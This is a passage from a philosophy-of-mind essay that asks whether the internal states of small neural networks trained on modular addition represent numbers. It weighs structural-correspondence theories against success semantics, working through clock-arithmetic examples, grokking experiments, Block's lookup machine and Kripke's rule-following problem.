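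A critic could reply that the map alone causes the difference in success, since the experimenter changed nothing else. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that a change to the map changes what the rat does, but whether it also changes the rat's success depends on the maze. Similarly, suppose an experimenter swaps an adding network's embeddings for 3 and 5, so that it now wrongly answers "0" to 5 + 4. If the experimenter also swaps the meanings of the input tokens "3" and "5", the problem becomes 3 + 4, and "0" is right. The change inside the network is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference in success on its own.

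Their account also addresses detectors. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with temperature, so its possible shapes form a series that mirrors the series of temperatures. But the thermostat would work just as well if the strip's shape at 33 degrees were more like its shape at 17 than its shape at 34, so long as each shape switched the furnace correctly. Similarly, in a bare list of sums, the stored code for 5 + 4 has to lead to "2", but how that code relates to the code for 6 + 3 makes no difference. On this theory, a list can give every sum correctly without having any structural content.

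Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, draw finer distinctions, asking whether a state carries information, whether the information is useful, whether its format is usable and whether the system actually uses it. The random embeddings of an untrained network already carry all the information about which number was input, because each token has a different embedding. This information is useful for adding, but its format is not convenient. Sine and cosine embeddings supply a convenient format, but the network does not use them until its later weights have been trained to combine them. Exploitation theorists, unlike Cummins, require that the system actually use the information.

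His charge of vacuity seems answerable in this setting. An experimenter can measure how evenly the points lie round a ring from the weights alone, then check whether more even rings go with better answers. Success may be part of what "content" means, but the explanation rests on the similarity, which is defined independently of success.

### Williams on language models

Williams applies the theory to language models that receive only text. It is disputed whether these models' states can be about anything else. Bender and Koller (2020) imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually replies in place of one of the islanders. The octopus cannot connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. Structural correspondence seems to offer a way for a model's states to be about more than text, because researchers have found that a model's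 states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours, and that some directions among its states follow the order of historical events.

Williams warns against inferring content too quickly from these findings. The match might be a coincidence, or a side effect of how people use colour words. The structure of that usage resembles the structure of the colours, so a model that exploited only the pattern of word use would end up resembling the colours too.

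On causal sensitivity, he cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. A model asked for the capital of Poland adds a particular list of numbers to its internal state and then produces "Warsaw". When the experimenters added the same list to the state for China, the model tended to produce "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it does concern relations between states, as a structural theory requires.

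Success relevance is harder, because it depends on what the model is supposed to be doing. Williams follows Shea in counting an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour. The first stage of a language model's training rewards it for predicting the next word, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but people kept writing "Warsaw", a model that answered "Warsaw" would predict the next word correctly while giving a false answer. Many models then go through a further stage in which people rate their answers, for honesty among other things. Williams argues that those models have the task of tracking the facts.

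Knowing a model's task doesn't settle which correspondence the model exploits. A model that only predicts words might still work out the true capital first, for instance to imitate a speaker who gets it wrong. Williams therefore proposes adjusting a model's states to fit the real geography more closely, then to fit the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. This test requires the geography and the word statistics to differ somewhere, as they probably do with Australia, which people may mention more often with Sydney than with its capital.

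Williams finds only part of this in the existing experiments. Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed two models' states for cities away from the correct coordinates, and the models got worse at naming the cities' countries. But these models had been trained only to predict words, whereas the experimenters scored them on geography. The experimenters also did not test any rival structure. Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world by structural correspondence, but that whether any do is still an empirical question.

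His test is hard to apply to an ordinary adding network. The obvious rivals are the facts of addition and the table of stored answers. These match perfectly, so no adjustment could favour one over the other. To separate them, an experimenter would have to put some wrong answers into the training set, as Power and colleagues did for a different purpose. Williams's historical argument is no easier to apply. Training pushes the network towards the stored answer even when that answer is wrong, which suggests that its task is to reproduce the table. But a program produced the stored answers by adding the numbers, so addition is also part of the history, one step further back.

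### How to show exploitation in an adding network

The experiment on the rat's map has a simple counterpart in an idealized network that adds on the seven-position clock with frequency 1 alone. Turning the point for 5 forward by 20 degrees, with everything else unchanged, makes a sum with a single 5 come out 20 degrees too far round. This is less than half the 51.4-degree step between neighbours, so the right answer still scores highest, but its lead over the runner-up shrinks from 0.38 to 0.09. The sum 5 + 5 comes out 40 degrees too far, so the network answers "4" instead of "3". It still gets the other 48 of the 49 problems right. After a turn of 30 degrees, it gets all 13 problems that contain a 5 wrong and the other 36 right.

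In a real version of this experiment, loss would be a better measure of success than accuracy, because accuracy falls in jumps while the right answer's lead over the others shrinks from the start. The experiment would also need a control, such as an equally large disturbance in a direction that the later weights do not use, which should not harm performance.

Nanda and colleagues already came close to such a test when they removed individual key frequencies from the scores and the loss rose sharply. Each frequency is a wave across all 113 positions, so removing one changes how the scores for different numbers are related, not just one score. Their method removes part of the match completely instead of weakening it by degrees, and it acts on the scores instead of the embeddings. Even so, the result is good evidence that the finished network meets the exploitation condition, and better evidence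 than any Williams could cite for language models.

### Which state stands for 1?

Exploitation answers the triviality objection but leaves another problem unsolved. Doubling every number on the seven-position clock turns every true sum into another true sum. For example, 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 6 + 3 = 2. Any other multiplier from 1 to 6 also preserves true sums, as the table shows.

| Multiply every number by | The state first labelled 1 becomes | 3 + 5 = 1 becomes |
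|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 + 5 = 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 + 3 = 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 + 6 = 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

This works because k(a + b) = ka + kb and because, when p is prime, multiplying by k never gives two numbers the same label. No other relabelling preserves addition, since the new label for 1 determines all the others. For example, 2 is 1 + 1, so its new label must be double that of 1. There are therefore p − 1 such relabellings, including the one that changes nothing, or 6 for p = 7 and 112 for p = 113. Six namings of the seven embeddings therefore share each relation, so the 5,040 possible namings gave only 840 relations.

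If a map f and a relation R meet the definition, then so do R and any of these relabelled maps, so the relation among the states doesn't determine which state stands for 1. It does determine which state stands for 0, because 0 is the only number that is its own double, and whether one state stands for twice the number another does.

Even the key frequencies depend on how the numbers are labeled. Nanda and colleagues' circuit has frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, but if each number t is renamed 14t, the same weights form a circuit with frequencies 1, 3, 11, 36 and 54.

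A structural theorist might object that a clock has an order as well as sums: 1 comes next after 0. Doubling every number preserves the sums but not this order. However, a theorist who requires the circuit to exploit a relation can't appeal to "next", because the circuit gives the next position no special role. Neighbouring points on the frequency-14 ring belong to numbers eight apart, and those on the frequency-35 ring belong to numbers 42 apart.

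The problem also shows a gap in the idea of a degree of similarity. Suppose an experimenter gives each token the embedding that belonged to its double. The embeddings are still the same seven points, so they mirror addition as well as before. But the network now answers 2(a + b) instead of a + b, which is right only when a + b is 0, so it solves 7 problems instead of 49. Success depends on a match under one particular map, so Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's variable X has no definite value until something fixes the map.

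### What the tokens can settle

The natural candidate for what makes an embedding stand for a particular number is its connection to a token. The token "1" always produces the same embedding, so perhaps that embedding stands for one because the token "1" produces it.

The tokens rule out some relabellings. The embeddings and the output weights that score the answers are separate sets of states, so they could be relabelled in different ways. For example, adding 1 to every input and 2 to every answer turns 3 + 5 = 1 into 4 + 6 = 3, which is also true modulo 7. Combining such shifts with the multiplications gives 42 relabellings for p = 7 and 12,656 for p = 113, most of which move even the 0. If an input token and the output token of the same name must stand for the same number, all the shifts are ruled out, and the number of relabellings is back to 6 for p = 7 and 112 for p = 113.

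It goes no lower, because the table of right answers has the same symmetry. Doubling every token in the complete table gives the same 49 sums in a different order. The table of 15 training problems lacks this symmetry, since it includes 1 + 0 = 1 but not 2 + 0 = 2. But this reflects only which problems the experimenter happened to select and has no bearing on which token stands for one.

The token "1" stands for one because people use that numeral for one. People also decide that a particular input and output are both "5", although they are at different places in the network. A theorist who relies on tokens therefore relies on human use, and the resulting content looks borrowed, much as tree rings have meaning for the forester but not for the tree.

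One way to avoid this is to hold that the states have content only up to relabelling. They would be about addition on a clock, and one state would stand for the double of what another stands for, but no state would be about the number one in particular. This is less odd than it sounds, because the sums themselves do not distinguish 1 from 2. Cummins could accept such a result, because he separates a representation's content from its target, the thing it is supposed to match on a given occasion, and lets use determine the target.

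Additional structure could also determine which number each state represents, without appealing to numerals. Doubling preserves sums but not products, since 1 × 1 = 1 would become 2 × 2 = 2, which is false. If a network used the same embeddings to add and to multiply, only one map between its states and the numbers would preserve both operations. Apart from the state for 0, only the state for 1 would give itself when multiplied by itself. This solution does not apply to a network that has learned only to add.

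Ramsey's division of labour would leave it to something other than structure, such as use, to determine which numbers a network's states represent. Most structural theorists could accept this without conceding much, because they already bring in use by requiring that the network exploit the match between its states and the numbers. A network cannot exploit a match to succeed unless something makes its answers right or wrong. These theorists still differ from success theorists in requiring that the right answers depend on that match.

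## Number content from success with a checker

Success theorists keep the standard of right and wrong answers that exploitation requires, but do without the match.

### From a chicken to a quiz

The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey (not the Ramsey who separated two questions about representation). In *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), he describes a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. One could say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous and useless if they are not. The chicken could have this belief without anything in it resembling a caterpillar or a poison. In general, any actions that are useful if and only if p holds could count as a belief that p.

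In 1990, J. T. Whyte developed this into a general theory of belief called success semantics. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes Whyte's principle that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, when the belief combines with any given desire to cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire. Suppose you believe that there are cookies in the cupboard. If you want one, you open the cupboard. If you want to keep them from your guests, you stand in front of it. Both actions will succeed if the cookies are there, and that shared condition for success is the content of the belief.

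Suppose a pupil wants full marks from a quiz program that asks for 5 + 4 on the seven-position clock. She believes the sum is 2, so she types "2", and the program marks her answer right if it matches the stored one. The program is a checker, and a pass fulfils her desire. If we replace the pupil with a network and the program with a table of stored labels, Whyte's principle seems to give the network's states content before anyone has looked at its embeddings. But it is strange for a sum to have a success condition, and it isn't obvious that a network wants or does anything.

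### Sums hold in every situation

On this clock, 5 + 4 could not have made anything other than 2, whereas cookies may or may not be in a cupboard. This necessity is a problem for success semantics. González de Prado Salas (2018) points out in *Still Unsuccessful* that the theory's defenders take the content of a belief to determine the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. Every true sum is true in all possible worlds, so the beliefs that 5 + 4 = 2, 1 + 1 = 2 and 3 + 3 = 6 all have the same truth condition. False sums also share a truth condition, since none of them is true in any possible world.

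The word "guarantees" also no longer singles out any particular fact. If "2" is the right answer to 5 + 4 whatever else is the case, then any fact guarantees that it is right, including the fact that there are cookies in the cupboard.

Frank Ramsey had two reasons not to apply his account of the chicken to arithmetic. He limits the account to beliefs that do not involve words or other symbols. He also holds, following Wittgenstein, that the propositions of pure mathematics are tautologies. Like "p or not p", they rule out no possibility, so he concludes that they express no attitude of belief. D. H. Mellor's more recent success theory, which Rumfitt (2016) examines in *Tempered Pragmatism*, is similarly limited to contingent beliefs, those that could have been true or false.

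One way out relies on the checker's stored answer being contingent. An experimenter could have stored "6" as the answer to 5 + 4, much as Power and colleagues gave some training problems the answers to other problems. A pass therefore depends on the stored label being "2". This gives each problem its own condition, but the conditions are about entries in a file, and a state that represents an entry as reading "2" is not about the number two. Taken one problem at a time, success gives us either a single content for all true sums or contents about labels.

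### Success over a family of problems

The better repair is to define success over many problems at once. The answer to each problem is necessary, but which problem the checker poses is contingent. Suppose it picks one of the 49 problems at random and some state leads the network to answer "2". The answer is right if the problem is 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 2 + 0, 3 + 6, 4 + 5, 5 + 4 or 6 + 3, and wrong for the other 42. The numbers in each of those seven problems add up to 2 modulo 7, so the state can have the content that the problem posed has the sum 2. This content is true on some occasions and false on others, and it differs from the content of a state that leads to "3".

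Mellor also distinguishes beliefs by their effects beyond a single action. In Rumfitt's account of his example, someone who wants cider walks to a pub because he believes that it is open and that it has cider. The walk succeeds only if both beliefs are true, so its success condition doesn't show which belief has which content. But if he wanted beer, the belief that the pub is open would still send him there, while the belief that it has cider would not.

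The same method can give content to parts of a representation, such as embeddings. Simon Blackburn's version of success semantics, as González de Prado Salas quotes it, is about such parts. Roughly, a part refers to a thing if the actions based on it typically succeed, when they do, partly because of something about that thing. The embedding for the token "5" contributes to the answers to 13 problems. Let x be the number it stands for, and suppose we already know what the other tokens stand for. Then the right answers to 5 + 4, 5 + 3 and 5 + 5 give three equations on the clock:

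x + 4 = 2

x + 3 = 1

x + x = 3

Each has the solution x = 5. Using several equations also protects against lucky successes. A network that treated 5 as 6 and 4 as 3 would still answer "2" to 5 + 4, because 6 + 3 is also 2, but it would answer "5" instead of "3" to 5 + 5. González de Prado Salas gives an everyday example of a lucky success, in which a traveller wrongly believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five but catches it because his watch is an hour fast.

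These equations assume that we know what the other tokens stand for. If we treat all seven tokens as unknown, the 49 sums are satisfied by each of the six relabellings that structural theories could not distinguish, and also by a solution in which every token stands for 0. Success with a checker therefore does not determine which state stands for one either.

Someone also has to decide which problems belong to the family. If it contains only the 15 training problems, the successes fit every table with those 15 entries as well as they fit addition. Each of the 34 empty cells can hold any of seven answers, so there are 7³⁴ such tables, or about 5 × 10²⁸.

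### What plays the part of desire and action

Whyte's principle applies to beliefs that combine with desires to cause actions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes "models" and "goals" as less loaded counterparts of beliefs and desires for machines. Chalmers thinks that even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70 degrees, though it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense.

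A thermostat's owner can use its dial to change the goal without changing the sensor's temperature reading. The adding network has no equivalent of the dial, because the whole network is set up to give the stored answer. No part of it could switch to another goal, such as giving wrong answers on purpose, while its states for the numbers stayed the same. Whyte relies on a variety of desires to isolate the content of a belief, but in the adding network only the variety of problems can isolate the content of a state.

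It is also unclear what would give the network's goal its content. Whyte faces a similar question about people, since explaining beliefs by desires and desires by beliefs is circular. He avoids the circle by appealing to reinforcement. At least in basic cases, a desire's content is the condition that both makes the desire go away and encourages the behaviour that brought the condition about. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* illustrates why both parts matter. A pint of sour milk may well end a desire for food, but it won't encourage anyone to drink sour milk the next time they are hungry.

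Training resembles the second part of this account because it strengthens whatever makes the stored answer more probable. Nothing in training clearly corresponds to the first part, since the network has no separate state that a right answer switches off. The aim seems to come from the training program, which defines success as low loss.

It is unclear whether matching a label counts as success in action, because the training program calculates the loss directly from the network's probabilities rather than from an answer the network submits. Nanay limits his version of success semantics to bodily actions, so it does not cover this case as it stands. A more permissive theorist could reply that the output has consequences for the network, because it leads to changes in the network's weights. This extension is reasonable, but it makes success a matter of what training favours, which is a weaker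 notion than getting what one wants.

Reinforcement learning on verified answers, a common way to train language models on mathematics, looks more like action. The model writes out a solution, a program checks the final answer, and training makes solutions that pass more likely. If we apply the simplest form of this to one addition problem, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other, the average reward is q, the probability of the right answer. Ordinary training on labels raises ln q, and reward training raises q. For any small change in the weights,

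change in q ≈ q × change in ln q

so on this problem both methods push the weights in the same direction on average. The push from rewards is weaker by a factor of q, which is about 1/113 for an untrained network on the 113-position clock.

Rewards therefore change the order of events without introducing a completely different standard of success. Training with a stored label can raise the probability of an answer that the network has never given, but if a checker only marks answers right or wrong, the network must give the right answer before training can reinforce it.

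### Locked cupboards and gusts of wind

In everyday life, an action can fail even if every belief behind it is true. Robert Brandom raised this objection in 1994, and Blackburn makes it too. In Nanay's version of the cookie example, you correctly believe the cookies are in the cupboard, but the door is locked and you have no belief about whether it is locked.

Whyte replies that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. If the door is locked, this "no-impediment belief" is false, so the failure no longer counts against the principle. Nanay argues that this reply fails under either definition of the belief. If it is a belief that people need in order to act, it may not exist, because people often attempt things they are unsure of, and not believing that a door is locked is different from believing that it is open. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success when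 added to the others, the principle becomes true by definition and explains nothing.

González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of emptiness is too quick, since we could still isolate a belief's content by comparing the different actions it causes, but he worries that we could never finish. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling might use it to cook pasta or to calibrate a thermometer. Rotten pasta would spoil only the meal and very salty water would spoil only the calibration, so comparing the two actions removes both conditions from the belief's content. Very low air pressure would spoil both actions, so this comparison can't remove it. Adding a third action might, but there could always be another obstacle that affects all the actions the person is disposed to perform.

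Blackburn asks what explains success when it is not an accident. If a bird catches an insect, part of the explanation is that the insect was where the bird represented it to be. This account allows for true beliefs that lead to failure. González de Prado Salas replies that the air conditions also help to explain the catch. Whether we mention them depends on our interests, and the content of the bird's state should not depend on our interests.

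Nanay weakens the principle in two ways. First, he applies it only to "pragmatic representations", the states that immediately guide an action. People who throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift their view to the left miss at first and then learn to hit the basket. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they relearn the throw. Nanay argues that relearning changes a pragmatic representation, since their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same. Second, he requires only that a correct pragmatic representation makes success more likely, whatever else is in the person's mind. You are more likely to grasp an apple if you have represented its position correctly, even though it might explode when you touch it.

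González de Prado Salas objects that too many conditions make success more probable. A frog in the northern hemisphere that shoots its tongue at a fly is more likely to catch it if the fly is also in the northern hemisphere, but the frog doesn't represent the fly's hemisphere. Choosing the condition that raises the probability most doesn't help. The frog is even more likely to succeed if the fly is in the right place and there are no gusts of wind, so the content would again have to include the absence of every possible obstacle.

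We can make this dispute exact with the seven-position clock. Suppose the checker picks a problem at random and the network answers "2". The table compares four candidates for the content of the network state that produces this answer.

| Condition | Chance that "2" is right if it holds | Chance if it does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| The first number is 5 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
| The sum is 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
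| The problem is 5 + 4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| The sum is 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last three conditions all make success more probable, so raising the probability of success is not enough to single one out. "The problem is 5 + 4" raises it to 1, as does "the sum is 2". Only "the sum is 2" is both necessary and sufficient for success, as Frank Ramsey originally required. His strict formula works here because the 49 problems exhaust the possibilities and no outside conditions interfere. The remaining obstacles are faults in the machinery, such as a wrong label in the table. Arithmetic thus largely removes the problem that has troubled success semantics most, though it adds the problem about necessary truths.

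### Theories that add a history

Whyte's principle does not mention the past, but Frank Ramsey's chicken avoids the caterpillars because of earlier bad experiences. Ruth Millikan (1984) and David Papineau (1987) give history a central role in their approach, called teleosemantics. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains the approach as a response to a problem Jerry Fodor raised about causes. If a horse in poor light triggers the same brain state that dogs usually trigger, why is the state about dogs, and not about dogs or badly lit horses? Teleosemanticists answer that a state's content depends on its function, which depends on how states of that kind guided successful behaviour in the past. On this view, the state is about dogs because dogs explain why it became part of the system, and the horse merely causes an error.

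Millikan's and Papineau's theories extend different versions of success semantics. According to González de Prado Salas, Millikan's is close to Blackburn's, since both look for the conditions common to normal successes. Blackburn has trouble saying which successes are normal without assuming what the states are about, but Millikan can point to the past successes that explain why natural selection preserved the mechanism. Papineau's is closer to an evolutionary version of Whyte's, on which truth guarantees success.

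Donald Davidson's Swampman is a well-known objection to strict historical theories of content. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a living person. Swampman walks and talks like the original, but natural selection had no part in making him, so on these theories his states are about nothing. Landau and Keren point out that the objection matters for artificial systems, which did not evolve either. They turn to Shea, who accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but thinks they could acquire it once he began to learn from feedback. On Shea's view, functions can come from learning and design as well as evolution.

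Training gives an adding network a history of feedback, so Shea's view could apply to it. A swamp network would be one whose random starting weights happened to equal those of a trained network. It would answer all 49 problems correctly without having learned anything, and a historical theorist would have to deny that any of its states were about numbers. An ordinary copy of a trained network differs because its weights come from the original's training, much as a gene's sequence comes from the selection of earlier copies.

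The network's history still doesn't settle which problems the content covers. Only two of the 15 training problems, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3, have the answer 2. Every past success with "2" therefore fits both the condition that the sum is 2 and the narrower condition that the problem is 5 + 4 or 6 + 3. The two conditions differ only on unseen problems such as 1 + 1, where the network has no past successes. This is Fodor's problem again, and a longer history with the same 15 problems would not solve it. A theorist who wants the broader content needs some reason to count the unseen problems.

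### Three versions of the theory

None of these philosophers has a theory made for adding networks, but their disagreements suggest three versions of one:

- On the checker-only version, a state has content as soon as a checker can mark the answers it leads to right or wrong.
- On the track-record version, a state has content only if it exists because the answers it led to passed the checker.
- On the whole-range version, a state has content only if it would lead to passing answers across the whole range of problems, seen and unseen.

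All three can use the same rule, that a state is about the condition under which the answer passes. They differ on which states have any content, and so on when a network first has some. Some cases other than ordinary grokking help distinguish them.

| Network | Checker-only | Track-record | Whole-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with random answers | content | no content | no content |
| Swamp network that adds perfectly by chance | content | no content | content |
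| Trained on all 49 problems, stores them as a list | content | content | content |

The table treats each requirement as sufficient for content, although the track-record and whole-range versions define their requirements only as necessary. The last row shows how much success theories differ from structural ones, under which a bare list has no number content.

The untrained network is the main problem for the checker-only version. It answers all 49 problems, and a checker can mark every answer, so the states behind these answers would have number content before training began. So would the states of a seven-sided die, if someone rolled it after reading out each problem. A defender could accept this and say that the die is usually mistaken, but the theory would then attribute false beliefs about numbers to a die, and such attributions don't explain what content was supposed to explain.

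This version also gives no reason to favour one checker over another. The same answers could go to a checker for addition, one for subtraction or one with a table of arbitrary entries. One of the 7⁴⁹ possible tables lists exactly the answers that the untrained network gives, so with that table as the checker, the network gets everything right. This is the counterpart of the triviality objection to structural theories, since someone can always find a checker under which random answers count as successes.

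The track-record version has a principled reply, because only one checker helped to shape the network. The whole-range version lacks this reply, because any network that always gives the same answer to the same problem will pass across the whole range if the checker's table copies the network's answers. A whole-range theorist therefore has to specify the checker independently, perhaps by appeal to the people who set the task, or add a track record.

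The track-record version requires that a state exist because its answers passed, but training on labels often works the other way round. At the start, the network gets most of its training problems wrong, and training adjusts it towards correct answers it has not yet given. The version fits better if it concerns why a state persists. Under weight decay, weights keep their size only where shrinking them would raise the loss on the training problems, so the weights that remain are there because of the right answers they support. The activation patterns behind particular answers last only as long as one calculation, so they would have to inherit their track record from the weights. Chalmers similarly distinguishes lasting attitudes, which a network would encode in its weights, from active ones, which it would encode in its activations. The persistence explanation does not cover the division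 network that Power and colleagues trained without weight decay, because nothing would have removed its idle weights.

The whole-range version has trouble accounting for error. If a state has content only when it would always lead to passing answers, no state with content ever leads to a wrong answer, so misrepresentation is impossible. Defenders of this version could make an exception for errors caused by damage or noise, so that a finished network with a few corrupted weights could still have a false state about a sum. They could also allow a few failures across the range, but they would then have to say how many. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues that content defined by success can also explain success, but that is a separate question.

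## What the memorizing network's correct answers are about

Structural and success theories seem furthest apart on the memorizing network, which gives thousands of right answers without, apparently, using anything that mirrors addition. The argument that they disagree about it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The memorizing network answers its training problems correctly.
2. It uses no structure that mirrors addition.
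3. According to structural theories, its states are about numbers only if it uses such a structure.
4. According to success theories, a state is about numbers if the answer it leads to passes the checker.
5. Structural theories therefore imply that the network has no number content at this stage, and success theories imply that it has some.

Premise 1 is a measurement. By about epoch 1,400, Nanda and colleagues' network was answering all of its roughly 3,831 training problems correctly. Premise 3 follows from the exploitation condition, which most structural theorists accept. Cummins rejects that condition, but he would reach the same conclusion if the network contained no such structure, even unused.

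Premises 2 and 4 are easier to contest. The evidence for premise 2 is that the network could still answer its training problems without the key frequencies, but other experiments have found arithmetic structure in networks that were still giving wrong answers. Premise 4 fits the checker-only version of the success theory and, less easily, the track-record version. It does not fit the whole-range version, because the memorizing network fails on most unseen problems.

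If both premises are true, many people would side with the structural theorists, because a stored table of answers doesn't seem to be about numbers. How far can we trust that intuition?

### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known stored table in philosophy is in a machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. A team of programmers lists every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is finite because people can type only finitely many strings of words in that time. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It replies sensibly to anything the judge might type, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it as well as on what the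 system does or would do.

Block's machine is only a logical possibility, since an objector he imagines puts the number of conversations it would have to list at 10¹⁵⁰⁰. But a list for modular addition is easy to build, even for the 113-position clock.

Block's verdict is about intelligence, and extending it to content would take further argument. He suggests that intelligence consists in having beliefs, desires and similar states that change one another in the right ways. A system could lack that and still have a few states that are about something. An encyclopedia isn't intelligent, but its article on whales is about whales. The lines on the machine's tape are also about things, and Block credits any clever pun among them to the programmer who thought of it.

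Block's explanation of why the machine's performance misleads us does carry over. He imagines Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but the intelligence behind them is the grandmasters'. Likewise, when the memorizing network answers "2" to 5 + 4, it repeats an answer that a program worked out before training began. If that answer is about numbers, that may be only because of the people who produced and use it, as with the encyclopedia's article about whales.

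The memorizing network also differs from Block's machine because it fails on most unseen problems, whereas Block's machine has a good reply to everything. Behaviour alone therefore distinguishes the memorizing network from the later network. The network that stores all 49 answers of the small table as a list is a closer counterpart to Block's machine. It answers exactly as an adding network does and differs only internally, so it has number content according to every version of the success theory but not according to structural theories.

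A success theorist could object that structural theories are too narrow because they demand one particular mechanism. But a theory can exclude one kind of processing without requiring any other particular kind. Block makes this point with imaginary Martians who behave like us but have a different psychology, and whom he counts as intelligent. A structural theorist can similarly accept both clock and pizza networks while excluding the list.

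The success theorist's other reply is to require that the answers not come from a stored table. Block considers a similar amendment to the behavioural test of intelligence, requiring a system to avoid searches that grow exponentially. He answers that this gives up the behavioural view, because it is a condition on internal processing. Excluding stored tables would give up the success-based view for the same reason.

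### A child who recites a times table

If a child can recite "seven eights are fifty-six" but could not work it out, most people would say that she has a true belief about numbers. She learned the answer by rote, much as the network did, so rote storage cannot by itself prevent the network's answers from being about numbers.

A child who speaks only English could learn to chant the times table in Chinese without knowing that the sounds are number words. A Chinese speaker would hear true statements about numbers, but it would be odd to say the child has beliefs about numbers. This is a small version of another of Block's examples, in which a person who understands only English memorizes responses in Chinese.

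The two children store their tables in the same way but differ in what else they can do with the words. The first child can count out seven apples, and she can see that "six" must be a wrong answer to seven eights because it is smaller than eight. The second child can only use the sounds to continue the chant. The memorizing network resembles the second child because its tokens occur only in addition problems.

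Both families of theory can explain the difference. A structural theorist can say that the first child's number words have places in a counting sequence that mirrors the numbers. A success theorist can say that the same words help her succeed at counting, sharing and shopping, and that only content about numbers fits all of these successes. The example therefore favours neither family, but it does show that the original intuition was about the wrong thing, because it is isolation that seems to deprive a recited answer of number content.

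This is a problem for anyone who wants to deny number content to the network before grokking but grant it afterward, because the network still cannot count apples and its tokens still occur only in addition problems. After grokking, its states are systematically related to one another, and a structural theorist can argue that these relations make up for the missing connections to counting and shopping. But the theorist has to defend that claim, and the ordinary intuition about recited tables doesn't support it.

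### Any other answers would have done as well

A better argument against number content is that the network could have stored random answers just as successfully. If we replaced the answers to the 15 training problems on the seven-position clock with random ones, so that 5 + 4 was labeled "6", a list could hold the new answers as easily as the old ones, and the program that marks them would pass all 15. The list's success therefore didn't depend on the original answers being sums. If the content of a state is supposed to help explain the success it leads to, then the states behind the original answers were not about sums.

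Power and colleagues' side experiment, in which networks learned thousands of randomly chosen answers, suggested that real networks can do the same. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) provide more direct evidence in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They trained one-layer transformers on the 113-position clock with completely random labels, so the networks could only memorize. The more training problems these networks had, the larger the weights they needed to produce a given score for the labelled answers. In networks that relied almost entirely on the Fourier circuit, the weights needed for a given score did not depend on the number of training problems. We would expect this if a memorizing network needs more weight for each answer it stores, while an adding network needs only enough for one procedure that covers them all.

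They also reversed the usual order by training networks on the full table until the networks added perfectly, then continuing the training on a small part of it. If that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining problems fell to nearly zero, an effect they call "ungrokking". Weight decay favours the solution that needs smaller weights, which is memorization when there are few enough problems. A network that can add will then lose its addition circuit, which suggests that stored answers are an alternative that competes with the circuit during training, rather than an early version of it.

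Varma and colleagues train networks on random labels to measure how large the weights must be to memorize the training data, and their theory treats the early stage of an ordinary run as the same kind of memorization. The theory's successful predictions support this assumption, but the experiment doesn't compare the two directly. To do so, one could train two copies of a network from the same starting weights, one on sums and one on random answers, and compare them when each has just learned all its training problems. If the copy trained on sums learned faster or needed smaller weights, the fact that its answers were sums would already be affecting how it memorized. The faint waves that He and colleagues found at the end of memorization are a reason to think this might happen.

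The sums do affect what happens later. No circuit for addition could fit a table of random answers, so the copy trained on random answers would never grok. This explains how the other copy changes, but not why it was already answering its training problems correctly, and number content was supposed to explain that earlier success.

### A different checker, a different content

Success theorists can reply that the substitution replaces the checker along with the answers. In the random case, "6" passes as an answer to 5 + 4 because the random table has "6" in that place, so the state behind it is about the random table. In the ordinary case, "2" passes because 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7, so the state is about a sum. If the checker helps to fix content, two networks can store their answers in the same way and still have states about different things, just as a notebook can hold phone numbers and birthdays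 in the same ink.

The reply seems right that a shared mechanism doesn't prove shared content, so the substitution argument needs its other premise, that content must help explain success. But in both cases the checker compares the network's output with a stored label, and only the file of labels differs. If the states of the network with random labels are about entries in a file, why aren't the ordinary network's states too?

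To show that the network's answers are about sums, a success theorist has to appeal to what the labels record. The natural basis is the history of the file, which a program filled in by adding in the ordinary case and by drawing answers at random in the random case. The notebook entry is similarly about a birthday because its owner wrote it down as one and will use it to send a card on the right day. The network has no such use for its answers, so the theory depends on whether the history of the labels is enough to make addition the network's standard, which raises a well-known problem about rules.

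### Addition or one of its rivals

Saul Kripke presented the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you now answer "125" to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, "quus", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 in every other case, so you should answer "5". All your past sums fit both operations. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic lets you remember everything you ever did or thought, and asks which of those facts makes it true that you meant addition. The same article quotes Paul Boghossian's remark that such arguments apply to anything said to have content, "whether it was mental or not", so they apply to a network too.

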